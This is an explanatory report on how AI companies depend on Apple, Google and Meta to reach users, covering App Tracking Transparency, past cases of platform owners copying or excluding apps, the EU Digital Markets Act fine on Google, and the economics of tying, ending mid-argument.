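# Platform dependence of AI companies: reaching users through Apple, Google, Meta and other platform owners

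## How AI companies reach users through other companies' platforms

Platform dependence is a company's reliance on a system that another company controls. For AI companies, it arises mostly on phones. OpenAI trains its own models and runs its own service, ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to a company figure quoted in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* (Siegler, 2026). But many of those people use ChatGPT as an app on an iPhone or an Android phone, and Apple and Google control the operating systems.

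A product that is "just an app" works only on terms set by another company, which can change them after the app maker has built the product and found its users. The terms cover whether the app is allowed on the phone, what it may do there, how it may charge, and how many taps users need to reach it. A company can usually give a desktop program directly to users, but in most countries an iPhone app has to come through Apple's App Store.

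Apple, Google and Meta are platform owners because each controls a system that other companies' products run on or pass through. A model provider trains AI models and offers them to users or developers. An application company sells a product that runs on AI models, often ones it did not train. A single company can have several of these roles. Google is a platform owner and a model provider, and Meta owns WhatsApp but reaches most of its own users through Apple's and Google's phones.

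### One request, from the phone to the model and back

Suppose someone says to a phone: book a table for two on Friday.

A spoken request first reaches a device, such as an iPhone made by Apple or an Android phone made by Samsung, Xiaomi, Google or another company. The manufacturer chooses which apps come preinstalled. The manufacturer and the owner of the operating system together choose which button or spoken phrase makes the phone start listening.

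Through iOS and Android, Apple and Google also decide whether an app may use the microphone, listen while another app is open, read what is on the screen or press a button inside a different app. These limits affect what AI companies build. In 2026, for example, OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a browser into a single desktop program. AppleInsider reported that the iPhone app would stay the same because Apple tightly controls how iPhone apps interact with the system and with each other.

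When a user presses the phone's assistant button, the request goes to the default assistant, the one the user gets without choosing. This is Siri on an iPhone and Google's Gemini on many Android phones. Many people keep the default because choosing another takes effort. Platform owners can also sell the default position. In June 2024, just after Apple announced that Siri would hand some questions to ChatGPT, Evans guessed in *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism* (2024) that Apple would next take bids for the default slot from Google and Microsoft's Bing.

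A user who prefers ChatGPT to Siri must first install it from an app store. Apple runs the App Store and Google runs Google Play. Both companies review apps and their updates, and each generally keeps a commission when a user subscribes through its payment system.

AI companies can avoid some of this dependence by offering their assistant as a contact inside a messaging service, where users type or speak requests in a chat without needing a new app. But the companies then depend on the messaging service's owner. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, moved in late 2025 to shut rival AI assistants out of the service.

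The app then sends the user's words from the phone to a server, where a model processes the request. A model provider's app uses the provider's own model. If the app belongs to an application company, that company sends the words to a model provider through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to call another's functions. The model provider sets the price of each call, how many calls it will accept, which uses it permits and when it retires the model.

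An assistant can show a simple answer on the screen, but booking a table is harder because a program has to act inside the restaurant service. In November 2026 Apple gave developers a preview of a system that lets any app offer its actions to Siri through an API called App Intents, so that Siri could make the booking without the user opening the app. Apple plans to release it in 2027. Siegler expects Apple to vet these connections when developers submit their apps. He notes that the other large AI companies are pursuing the same result through separate connections to each service, which the user has to log in to and authorise. The operating system's owner has an advantage at this last step as well as the first.

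AI companies that reach users through another company's platform depend on the platform owner, and those that rent their models also depend on the model supplier. OpenAI needs Apple's permission for nearly everything its iPhone app does before the user's words leave the phone, but it controls its own model. A small company that sells a note-taking app and rents a model from Anthropic to write the summaries needs the same permissions from Apple. It also depends on Anthropic, which can raise its prices or start selling its own note-taking app. The small company has less bargaining power with both Apple and Anthropic.

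### App Tracking Transparency and Meta's $10 billion

The best-documented example of the harm a platform's change of terms can do comes from advertising. Until 2021, every iPhone by default gave apps a code, called the identifier for advertisers, that identified the device but didn't name its owner. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* gives the example of someone who sees an ad for a dog toy on Instagram, which Meta owns, and later buys the toy from the pet shop Chewy. With the code, Meta could connect the purchase to the ad, then show the advertiser that the ad had worked and aim it at other likely buyers.

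In January 2021, Apple (2021) announced that apps would soon need users' permission to track them across other apps and websites. The rule, called App Tracking Transparency, took effect that April. Before tracking users, apps had to show a prompt with two buttons, one of which read "Ask App Not to Track". About 80 to 85 percent of users refused. Apple withheld the code used to track those users across apps, so Meta could no longer see when they bought something from a retailer such as Chewy.

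Apple's changes hurt Meta's business even though nothing in Meta's own apps had changed. On February 2, 2022, Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that the changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year, according to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022). Meta's advertising revenue in 2021 was about $115 billion, or 97 percent of its total revenue according to Fortune (2022), so the estimated cost was roughly 9 percent of a year's advertising revenue. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter the next day, but that fall is a poor measure of Apple's power because Meta's executives also described strong competition from TikTok and forecast slow growth on the same call.

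The $10 billion was a forecast, made in February for the year ahead, though people often quote it as a loss that Meta suffered. When asked how he had arrived at it, Wehner said that it added up the effects of several iOS changes and that Meta could not be precise. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022), Susan Li, then vice-president of finance, explained that the company had modelled its revenue with the data it could use before the change and again with the data it could use after. She added that it was hard to separate Apple's effect perfectly from other pressures on advertisers, such as supply problems. The figure is therefore an interested party's estimate, and it depends on modelling what revenue would have been without the change. Its order of magnitude is plausible, but the exact number should not be given much weight.

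Outside economists found that the damage also reached online sellers that advertised through Meta. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers that had relied heavily on Meta's advertising with sellers that had relied on it less. The heavily dependent sellers lost between 8 and 40 percent of revenue relative to the others, depending on the estimation method, and small firms bore most of the loss. These sellers depended on Apple through Meta, though many had probably never thought of Apple as a supplier. The note-taking company's customers similarly depend on a phone maker and a model provider whose terms they have never read.

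The harm did not extend to the App Store as a whole. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, revised June 2026) followed apps on Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change, using Google's store as the comparison. The number of apps on the App Store dipped but soon recovered, and the volume of reviews and the average rating changed little. Developers did not leave, although advertising firms had predicted they would. The two findings are compatible because a rule can leave a platform healthy overall and still do great harm to companies that depended on what it removed.

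Apple has been accused of applying the rule unevenly. Wehner, speaking for a competitor, complained on the call that Apple had favoured Google's search advertising by exempting browsers from the prompt, while collecting billions of dollars a year from Google. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, later concluded that Apple had held other companies' apps to a stricter standard of consent than its own, according to The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules*. Economists and regulators call such conduct self-preferencing. Apple agreed to drop the word "tracking" and a warning symbol from the prompt. The authority closed the case on August 17, 2026, more than five years after the prompt came into use, and gave Apple four months to comply (PPC Land, 2026).

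### What Zuckerberg concluded

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw the danger well before Apple acted. In June 2015 he wrote to colleagues, "We are vulnerable on mobile to Google and Apple". Blake J. Harris first reported the email in the book *The History of the Future*, and it circulates as Zuckerberg (2015), *VR / AR strategy and One*. Zuckerberg expected virtual and augmented reality headsets and glasses to become the next major computing platform in about ten years. He argued that Meta, then called Facebook, had to own both that platform and its most important apps, because apps alone would leave it in the same position. In October 2021, six months after the tracking prompt arrived, he wrote in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) that living under other platforms' rules had "profoundly shaped" his views, and that high fees and lack of choice were holding back the internet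 economy.

Reality Labs, the division that builds the headsets meant to remedy this dependence, had an operating loss of $10.2 billion in 2021, about as much as Wehner expected Apple's changes to cost Meta in 2022. The ten years mentioned in the email have passed, and people still reach Meta's apps mainly by phone.

In the email, Zuckerberg also frankly described how platform owners profit. He wrote that most of the value in a modern operating system comes from giving its owner's services an advantage on the devices that run it. He objected to Meta's lack of this advantage rather than to the practice itself, and he wanted to buy Unity, whose software many developers use to make games, partly so that Meta's services could become the defaults for those developers.

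By 2025 Mark Zuckerberg's public argument had shifted towards openness. He said phones should be as open as desktop computers, according to MacRumors' *Mark Zuckerberg Reflects on How Apple's Strict Rules Hurt Facebook* (2025). AppleInsider also reported him saying that Meta's belief in an open AI platform was "partially the legacy of what's happened with mobile platforms". Meta was then releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. This protects developers from a model provider that changes its terms, but an app that runs on Llama still needs Apple's approval to reach an iPhone.

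### Interoperability, absorption, foreclosure and the Digital Markets Act

Interoperability here means an outside product's ability to use a platform's functions as well as the owner's own product can. It can be partial, as when an assistant can hear the user but cannot see the screen. Zuckerberg worried about partial interoperability with Unity. If Google bought Unity, he expected that Google would never get round to improving its connection with Meta's headsets, rather than announce that Unity would stop supporting them.

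Absorption happens when a platform owner adds to its own product a function that an outside company already sells. Apple's developers call this "sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that destroyed an independent one named Watson. The journalist Nilay Patel applied the word to OpenAI in June 2026, in an interview in Kafka (2026), *Apple’s New Siri Sure Looks Like a Break-up Note With ChatGPT*. In his view, Apple's new Siri, which users could open with a button on the phone, amounted to a replacement for the free version of ChatGPT.

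A company forecloses rivals when it denies them the access or customers they need to compete. Absorption can happen without foreclosure. If Apple offers a good free assistant and ChatGPT can still do everything on the phone that Siri can, users have gained a choice, even if OpenAI is worse off. Apple would be foreclosing rivals if it reserved for Siri the functions that a competing assistant needs. Much of the legal argument over AI on phones is about which of these two situations exists.

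The European Union has a law aimed at the second, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It imposes duties on gatekeepers, large platform owners that the EU Commission designates for particular services. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets three tests:

- yearly turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- a platform service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU;
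- at least 10,000 business users of that service a year.

The first gatekeeper designations under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), in September 2023, covered Apple's iOS and App Store, Google's Android and Google Play, and Meta's WhatsApp, among others. A gatekeeper must let users change certain defaults, allow other app stores on its operating system, avoid ranking its own products above rivals', and give outside companies free and effective interoperability with functions that its own products use. The DMA sets these duties in advance, whereas ordinary competition law mostly requires an authority to prove harm case by case after the event. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

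### What app makers get in return

Platform owners and their defenders answer that this leaves out what app makers receive. A three-person company can put an app on the App Store and sell it the same week in more than a hundred countries. Apple hosts the download, takes the payment, handles refunds and much of the sales tax, and screens for malicious software. Most importantly, people will install a program from an unknown maker because they trust the store, and that trust is hard to buy. Siegler thinks people trust Apple far more than they do OpenAI or Meta, and gives this as one reason Apple's version of an assistant that acts inside apps might win.

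A platform owner's control can also benefit users directly. Four in five people refused tracking once Apple made it easy to do so. Meta's loss therefore came partly from a change that most iPhone users wanted. An app maker that gave up tracking on its own would have lost advertising income to competitors that kept tracking, so a rule for all apps probably had to come from the platform owner or a legislature.

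OpenAI reached 1.2 billion weekly users without owning a phone or an operating system, which is evidence against the idea that platform owners can stop a popular product from growing. It is weaker evidence that they cannot hurt one later. Some 2.8 billion people were already using at least one of Meta's apps every day when Wehner gave his estimate.

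## Earlier cases of platform owners absorbing or shutting out other companies' products

Long before AI assistants existed, platform owners had done most of what AI companies now fear. They have copied outside products and shipped the copies with their systems, sometimes with access the originals lacked. Microsoft bundled a browser with Windows to head off a rival platform. Facebook and Twitter cut apps off from data, and Google ranked other companies' services below its own. The harm and the legal treatment varied widely.

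### Watson, Luna Display and Duet Display

Apple released Sherlock in 1998 as a search tool for the Mac. As web access spread, Apple extended it to web search engines through plug-ins, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of local search* (2025). In November 2001 Karelia Software, a small Californian company, released Watson as a companion to Sherlock. Watson fetched film times, parcel locations, eBay auctions and similar information from websites and showed it in its own window, so users didn't need a browser.

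Apple announced Sherlock 3 in May 2002 and shipped it free with that year's version of Mac OS X. In The Mac Observer's *Watson Developer Speaks Out Against Apple; Plans Port To Windows*, Dan Wood, who created Watson, said he had counted 11 tools on Apple's page for Sherlock 3 and that nine had counterparts in Watson. On the day of the announcement, Apple also gave Watson an award for the most innovative Mac OS X software. Wood refused Apple's offer of a job on the Sherlock team. Phil Schiller, Apple's marketing chief, replied that Sherlock had been an internet search tool before Watson existed. Wood didn't dispute that, but complained that Apple could have chosen from hundreds of possible web services and had picked the ones he had already built.

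Watson lasted two years after Apple released its competing Sherlock 3, although the usual story of "sherlocking" is that Apple simply destroyed it. Karelia Software's *Watson Product FAQ* called Sherlock 3 slower and less capable than Watson and predicted that Watson would stay ahead. In 2004 Karelia made a deal with Sun Microsystems for Watson's technology and stopped supporting the Mac version that October. According to 512 Pixels, little came of Sun's plan to rebuild Watson in Java. Karelia moved on to Sandvox, a program for building websites, and Neowin's *Developer Hopes Apple Lightning Won't Strike Twice* describes Wood's worry that Apple was about to release a competing product again. Apple released its own website builder, iWeb, in January 2006.

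Astropad, a small company, sold Luna Display, a device that turned an iPad into a second screen for a Mac. According to Astropad's *Our Financials, Two Years After Getting Sherlocked by Apple*, Apple invited the company's founders to its headquarters several times to present the device and bought thousands of dollars' worth of units. In June 2019 Apple announced Sidecar, a free Mac feature that did the same thing.

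Luna's sales began to dip in April, when the first rumours appeared. By September, when Sidecar shipped, they had fallen to 13 percent of their February rate. By April 2021 they had recovered to about half the February rate. These are the company's own figures, and Sidecar may not account for the whole fall, because Astropad stopped advertising in June to save money. The shift to remote work during the pandemic and Apple's faster new Macs helped sales recover, but Astropad also added a way to use one Mac as a screen for another, which Sidecar could not do, and rewrote its software to run on Windows. The company survived, and MacRumors (2026) covered its newest product, an app for supervising AI agents that run on a Mac.

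The company behind Duet Display, an older app with the same function, was better prepared. Its founder, Rahul Dewan, said he had expected Apple's move "from day one", 9to5Mac reported. By then he had spent about two years shifting the company towards remote-work tools. Duet already worked with Windows PCs, and it soon added support for Android tablets, according to AppleInsider's *Duet Display update will allow Mac users to extend displays*.

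### Tile and the parental-control apps

Sidecar took Astropad's customers, but Luna Display still worked as well as before. Tile, which sells small trackers that people attach to keys or wallets and find with a phone app, had a worse problem. Kirsten Daru, the company's general counsel, told a US House subcommittee how its relationship with Apple had changed (*Testimony of Kirsten Daru*, 2020). Apple had sold Tile's trackers in its shops since 2015, and in 2018 an engineer and a designer from Tile went to Apple to work on a way to find lost Tiles through Siri. In 2019 reports appeared that Apple was planning its own tracker. Apple stopped selling Tile's products and later hired the engineer.

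That September Apple released iOS 13. A tracking app needs the phone's location even when the app is closed, to record where the phone last detected the keys. iOS 13 moved the necessary permission, "Always Allow", deep into the phone's settings. Users who found it then received repeated prompts suggesting that they turn it off. Apple's Find My app got its location permission by default during the phone's standard set-up, showed no such prompts and could not be deleted. Daru also said that Apple had given no sign that Tile could use ultra-wideband, a short-range radio in new iPhones that locates objects more precisely.

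Apple said the changes protected users from apps that collected their location without permission, according to MacRumors' *Tile Decries Apple's iOS 13 Location Tracking Changes* (2020). That is a good reason for asking users before sharing their location, but a poor one for asking them repeatedly about Tile and not about Find My. According to Daru, Apple replied that Find My was part of the operating system. Apple itself, however, had decided what the operating system included. After a newspaper article on the dispute, Apple told Tile that it would restore the easier permission during 2020.

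Apple launched AirTag, a tracker with ultra-wideband, in April 2021. In the same month it opened the Find My network to outside trackers that worked through Apple's app, but Tile, a competing tracker maker, did not join. That November Life360 (2021), which makes a family location app, announced that it would buy Tile for $205 million. Tile had raised $141 million since 2012, and Tech Newsday calculated in *Tile Inc, Apple Critic, Acquired by Life360 For $205 Mln* (2021) that its investors received about 1.45 times their money. That return is disappointing for a venture investment but not disastrous. According to Sohail's *Apple’s AirTag Competitor Tile Gets Acquired by Location Tracking Specialist Life360*, AirTag's release even helped Tile's revenue, presumably because Apple's marketing made people aware of such trackers.

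Tile now matters to its owner, Life360, mainly as a way to sell subscriptions. In Yahoo Finance's *Life360 (LIF) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Life360's managers said they had decided to take Tile out of physical shops and sell it online. Life360 (2026) reported company-wide quarterly revenue of $159 million, up 38 percent in a year, and about 102 million monthly users.

Parental-control apps let parents limit how long children use a phone and which apps they open. In 2018 Apple added Screen Time, which does much of this, to iOS. Over the following year Apple removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular parental-control apps, according to an April 2019 analysis by the New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower. One of them, OurPact, had been getting about 80 percent of its revenue from the iPhone app that Apple removed.

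Apple's security argument was stronger against parental-control apps than against Tile. Many of these apps relied on mobile device management, a technology that lets employers control their staff's phones. It can expose a phone's location, installed apps and email accounts, and Apple objected to unknown companies having such control over children's phones. However, Apple had approved these apps for years and acted against them only after launching its own product, Screen Time. In June 2019 it allowed the technology again under stricter conditions, and OurPact returned to the store. In 2021, three years after launching Screen Time, Apple gave outside developers an API for its functions, which showed that a safer method was possible.

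### Microsoft and Netscape

Microsoft attacked Netscape to protect Windows as well as to compete in browsers. In the mid-1990s Windows had the most users, which attracted developers, whose programs in turn attracted more users. Netscape's browser, Navigator, ran on Windows, Macs and Unix machines and had its own APIs. If developers began to write for the browser, users would have less reason to care which operating system they had. In a May 1995 memo to his executives, Bill Gates wrote that Netscape's strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system".

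Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, for free and built it into Windows. It also used contracts to keep Netscape's Navigator away from users, barring PC makers from removing Internet Explorer or rearranging the start-up sequence to promote a rival. It gave AOL, then the largest American internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer and largely keeping Navigator from its subscribers. Microsoft also threatened to stop making Office for the Mac unless Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser.

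In June 2001 a US appeals court ruled unanimously that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs. The judges examined the conduct act by act:

- Most of the restrictions on PC makers broke the law, and so did the deals with AOL and Apple.
- Microsoft had also acted illegally in mixing the browser's code with that of Windows and in giving users no ordinary way to remove it, because it offered no adequate reason for either.
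- Developing a good browser and giving it away was legal.

The court rejected a separate finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market and overturned an order to break up the company. It also sent back the claim that tying the browser to Windows was illegal in itself, and the government then dropped it.

Microsoft had stopped Navigator too early for anyone to prove that it would have grown into a real alternative to Windows, a problem that most of these cases share. The court asked only whether the conduct was reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, and it refused to let monopolists crush "nascent, albeit unproven, competitors".

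The ruling came too late for Netscape. Its shareholders received AOL stock, worth $4.2 billion when AOL agreed to buy the company in November 1998, but Navigator lost nearly all its users to Internet Explorer. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle a lawsuit, and AOL ended support for the browser in 2008. Netscape had published Navigator's code in 1998, and the project that followed eventually led volunteers and former employees to build Firefox.

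### Vine, Meerkat and the Twitter clients

In 2013, Mark Zuckerberg used Facebook's control over its platform against another company's app, two years before he complained that Apple and Google had too much power over Facebook. On January 24, Twitter released Vine, an app for six-second looping videos that let new users find their friends through a Facebook API. A Facebook executive proposed cutting off that access the same day, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." A committee of the British Parliament published the exchange in 2018.

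Vine still grew, and by April 2013 it was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Facebook's Instagram added video that June. Twitter never found a good way to make money from Vine, Vine's most popular performers left for services that paid them better, and Twitter announced its closure in October 2016. Facebook's decision made it harder for Vine to recruit users, but it probably wasn't the main reason Vine closed almost four years later. The US Federal Trade Commission included the episode in a 2020 lawsuit against Facebook. A judge rejected that part of the case in 2021, partly because American law generally lets a company refuse to deal with competitors and partly because the conduct was too old.

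Twitter did much the same to Meerkat, an app released in February 2015 that let people broadcast live video from their phones to their Twitter followers. Two weeks after the release, Twitter confirmed that it had bought a competing app, Periscope, and stopped Meerkat from importing users' Twitter connections. Meerkat's chief executive said the company had two hours' notice. Within a year he had told investors that live broadcasting wasn't working as a daily habit, and the team built a group video app, Houseparty, which Epic Games bought in 2019. Twitter shut down Periscope in 2021.

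Third-party clients, apps made by other developers for reading and writing Twitter posts, helped Twitter grow before it had its own iPhone app, which it got by buying one of them, Tweetie, in 2010. In 2012 Twitter capped the number of users a new client could have. In January 2023, under Elon Musk, it disabled the largest remaining clients without warning, and a week later it changed its rules to forbid them. The makers of two of these apps, Tweetbot and Twitterrific, had to ask subscribers to give up refunds that the small companies could barely afford. Tweetbot's maker, Tapbots, released a similar app for Mastodon, a social network that no single company controls.

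How much these companies lost depended on what the platform supplied. Vine lost one way of finding new users, Meerkat lost its main way, and Tweetbot lost all the content it displayed.

### Google Search and the €460 million fine

Ranking is a less visible way of shutting out a product. Google Search sends people to specialised services that compare prices, list hotels or report football scores, and Google offers many of these services too. It can place its own services at the top of the page, with pictures and filters, and show competitors as plain links further down.

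Foundem, a British price-comparison site that a married couple launched in 2006, dropped far down Google's results within days. The couple complained to the EU Commission in 2009. Foundem closed in 2016. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Other comparison sites have since sued for compensation. By July 2026 they had won hundreds of millions from Google, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal it had ended the abuse. But in a case brought by the Swedish payments company Klarna, a Stockholm court found that the abuse had never stopped. PPC Land puts Google's loss in that case at £950 million.

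The European Commission acted against Google again, this time under the Digital Markets Act. On July 23, 2026, it fined Google €460 million for favoring its own services in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million total concerned Google Play. The full search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games.

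The decision applies a test with three parts, according to PPC Land's account:

1. Google shows a service of its own, distinct from its search engine, in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Most of the argument was over whether Google's panels count as search results. Google said that a search engine may answer in any format, so a panel of football scores is a search result. The EU Commission looked at what each panel does and where its contents come from. Someone who searches for "play solitaire" gets a game that Google wrote, and playing it isn't searching the web. The sports panel relies mostly on data that Google licenses from selected suppliers, while sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe appear as ordinary results. The Commission also held that Google does not treat rivals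 equally if they must become its business partners to get equal prominence, because this makes them suppliers to Google's product.

The EU Commission's decision on Google is poor evidence of how much Google's ranking harmed its rivals, because the Digital Markets Act (DMA) did not require the Commission to show that Google had harmed anyone. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the American court had to decide whether each of Microsoft's acts damaged competition.

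The fine was about 0.13 percent of the yearly turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or less than half a day's revenue. The legal maximum was about €35.6 billion. The order to change the results page matters more than the fine. Google can give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove that prominence from its own, and it had 60 days to comply. The EU Commission said Google had made "substantial progress" in tests of new designs. On the day of the decision, CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) called the decision a milestone but said that how compliance would work remained unresolved.

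The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's results, or AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to both, and talks continue. PPC Land thinks the reasoning could apply with little change. That seems hasty, because AI Overviews draw largely on pages Google has crawled, so they resemble search more than the licensed sports panel does. The reasoning would be easier to apply to a feature that books a hotel.

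### Dropbox, Spotify and Google Maps

In December 2009 Steve Jobs offered to buy Dropbox, which syncs files across a person's devices. When its founders declined, he told them that Dropbox was a feature, not a product. Apple launched iCloud in 2011, and Google and Microsoft also sold online storage. Dropbox went public in 2018 and had about $2.5 billion in revenue and 18 million paying users in 2024. Its revenue grew by only about 2 percent that year, which partly supports Jobs's view.

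Spotify did better. It grew from 20 million paying subscribers in June 2015, when Apple launched Apple Music and put it on every iPhone, to more than 280 million by late 2025. It paid Apple's commission for part of that time and complained to the European Commission about Apple's rules.

Google Maps was the iPhone's built-in map service until September 2012, when Apple replaced it with its own. Apple's maps were so poor at first that Tim Cook, the chief executive, apologised and suggested customers use competitors' products. Google released a separate iPhone app in December, which people downloaded 10 million times in two days. But by 2015 Apple said that people used its maps on iPhones more than three times as often as the next most popular map app. Google Maps lost most of its use on the iPhone but remained widely used around the world, helped by Android.

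### What separates the survivors from the casualties

People usually credit a company's survival to working on several platforms, holding users' data, having a network of users, or selling more than one function. The cases above provide some support for each explanation.

| Product | On other platforms when the owner acted | What users would lose by leaving | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | No | Little | Mac version ended after two years |
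| Luna Display | No | The device they had bought | Sales fell by 87 percent, then partly recovered |
| Duet Display | Partly: Windows PCs, but with an iPad | Little | Moved into remote work; still on sale |
| Tile | Yes | Their trackers and a network of other users' phones | Sold for $205 million |
| Navigator | Yes | Bookmarks | Sold with Netscape; lost its users |
| Tweetbot | No: it needed Twitter | Little | Closed; maker moved to Mastodon |
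| Dropbox | Yes | Stored files and shared folders | Independent, slow growth |
| Spotify | Yes | Playlists and listening history | Independent, fast growth |
| Google Maps | Yes | Saved places | Lost most iPhone use; strong elsewhere |

Supporting several platforms has been the most successful defense. All three of the well-known survivors did so, and Astropad, Duet and Wood each turned to Windows or Android when Apple moved against them. It brings in revenue that the platform owner can't cut off, and it gives the product features the owner has little reason to copy. Apple, for example, gains nothing from helping people share files between two Windows PCs. But it didn't save Navigator, which Microsoft attacked because it ran on several platforms.

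Stored data helped Dropbox because moving years of files is tedious, whereas switching from Navigator to Internet Explorer took almost no effort. A network of users helps only when the company has built its own. Meerkat relied on Twitter's network, and Tile's was much smaller than the one Apple could build from hundreds of millions of iPhones. Having other products to sell helped Duet when Sidecar arrived, but Spotify sold little except music when Apple Music launched.

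Dropbox, Spotify and Google Maps may have survived on the iPhone partly because Apple chose not to shut them out, and not only because of their own strengths. Apple competed with all three and gave its own versions better placement, but it left their apps available and mostly working. Twitter, by contrast, disabled Tweetbot completely. Spotify's playlists would not have protected it on the iPhone if Apple had removed the app.

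By these measures, ChatGPT looks more like Spotify than Watson because it runs on every major phone and computer, stores users' past conversations and has many functions. A small company that sells one AI function on one kind of phone is in Watson's position.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones people remember. Wood and Astropad's founders were angry enough to speak publicly, and Astropad was still in business to publish its figures. Dropbox is famous because it survived. Many apps must have closed quietly after Apple or Google added their function, and many others probably noticed no difference. Nine or ten cases can show what a platform owner can do and how a company might respond, but not how often this happens or what the average effect is. To study those questions, economists have compared large numbers of apps.

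### The platform owners' defence

Platform owners reply that users gain when a useful function becomes free and built in. Sidecar gave a second screen to millions of people who would never have paid for Luna Display. Few people would now want a computer without a browser. The American court accepted part of this reasoning when it declined to hold Microsoft liable for giving Internet Explorer away.

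In June 2021, when Congress was considering laws to limit such conduct, Apple (2021) defended its practices in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee. It wrote that it offered about 70 of the nearly 2 million apps on its store and had no incentive to discriminate, because good outside apps attract people to the iPhone. It said it limited access to APIs only for a compelling independent reason, such as safety or performance. It also warned that if rivals could use everything Apple built, they would benefit from its investment without paying, and Apple would have less reason to invent new features.

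The count of apps proves little. Schiller made the same argument about Watson in 2002, citing 10 applications out of 3,500, but it did not help Wood that Apple had left the other 3,490 alone. Apple's own apps also come with the phone and cover what people do most, such as messaging, photographs, music and maps. The argument about incentives is better, since Apple would lose iPhone sales if Spotify or Google Maps were no longer available on the iPhone. But this incentive protects popular apps far more than obscure ones, and Tile was not popular enough that many people would buy an Android phone to keep using it.

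Integration can also make a product better in ways that an outside company cannot match. From its first day, AirTag could use hundreds of millions of iPhones to locate lost objects, and Apple could design the radio, software and tracker together. Taking such advantages away harms users. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Google as saying that the changes it has already made to Search under the DMA are "the biggest downgrade in the product's history", though Google has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a traveller who wants a map of hotels with prices may well prefer Google's panel to another page of links, even if the panel has taken visitors from the companies behind those links.

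## Why a platform owner copies, tolerates or excludes the apps that run on it

Apple defended itself to Congress by arguing that good outside apps sell iPhones. This is a version of an argument that economists associated with the University of Chicago had worked out by the 1950s, and which still influences American courts. The argument is better than angry app makers tend to admit, but it depends on conditions that often fail on phones. When they fail, a platform owner can gain by harming the apps that make its platform useful.

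### Why an owner gains from good apps

Two products that people use only together yield one monopoly profit, and a company that controls one of them can already collect it. Michael Waldman, an economist at Cornell University, uses left and right shoes to explain this in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Bundling & Tying* (2021); the prices below are invented. Suppose one company makes all the left shoes, many companies compete to make right shoes, and the most profitable price for a pair is $100. Competition holds the price of a right shoe at its cost, $20, so the left-shoe company can charge $80 for a left shoe. If it took over right shoes as well, it could charge $100 for the pair, but it would be no better off because it would have to spend $20 making the right shoe.

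Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, call the broader principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies". In their example, each user values a games console at $100 if many companies compete to make games, but at only $70 if one company monopolises the games, because they get worse or more expensive. A console owner that took over the games to earn $20 per user from them would lose overall, because it would have to cut the console's price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. But if it could improve the games enough to make the console worth $105, while breaking even on them, it should enter the market, and users would be better served.

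On this reasoning, a platform owner tolerates outside apps when they are good and replaces them when it can do better. Many owners open their systems even when no law requires it. CERRE's *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026) notes that some use their degree of openness to distinguish themselves from competing platforms.

The argument holds only if the owner can charge more when apps improve. Apple can raise the price of an iPhone, but Google and Meta charge users nothing for Android and WhatsApp. In the same issue of CPI Antitrust Chronicle, the economist Jay Pil Choi explains that the owner of a free product may be unable to collect the value that a better outside product creates. The owner may then prefer to exclude that product and earn the money itself. Advertising recovers some of the value, since people who use a service more see more ads. Even so, Apple has more reason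 to welcome a good outside assistant than Meta has.

A commission on app sales also lets a platform owner collect more from someone who spends $500 a year on apps than from someone who spends $5, which a single phone price can't do. Waldman compares this to IBM, which once charged heavy users of its machines more by requiring customers to buy its punch cards, and he finds the motive plausible for Apple's App Store. The same motive can lead an owner to block efficient products. Farrell and Weiser give the example of a cable company that stops customers streaming video over its internet connection, because streaming would undercut the premium channels that its keenest viewers pay extra for.

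### Tying a product to drive a rival out

A company ties two products when it sells one only to people who also take the other. Choi gives an example in which tying looks foolish. One company has a monopoly on product A, which every customer values at $10. It also makes a version of product B worth $10, while a rival's version is worth $11. Production costs nothing. If the company sells the products separately, it earns $10 per customer from A. Competition drives its price for B to zero, and the rival sells its better version for $1.

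Now the company sells A and B only as a bundle. The rival would cut its price to zero rather than lose customers, and at that price its product gives each customer $11 of value. The bundle is worth $20, so the company can charge at most $9, and tying has cost it $1 per customer.

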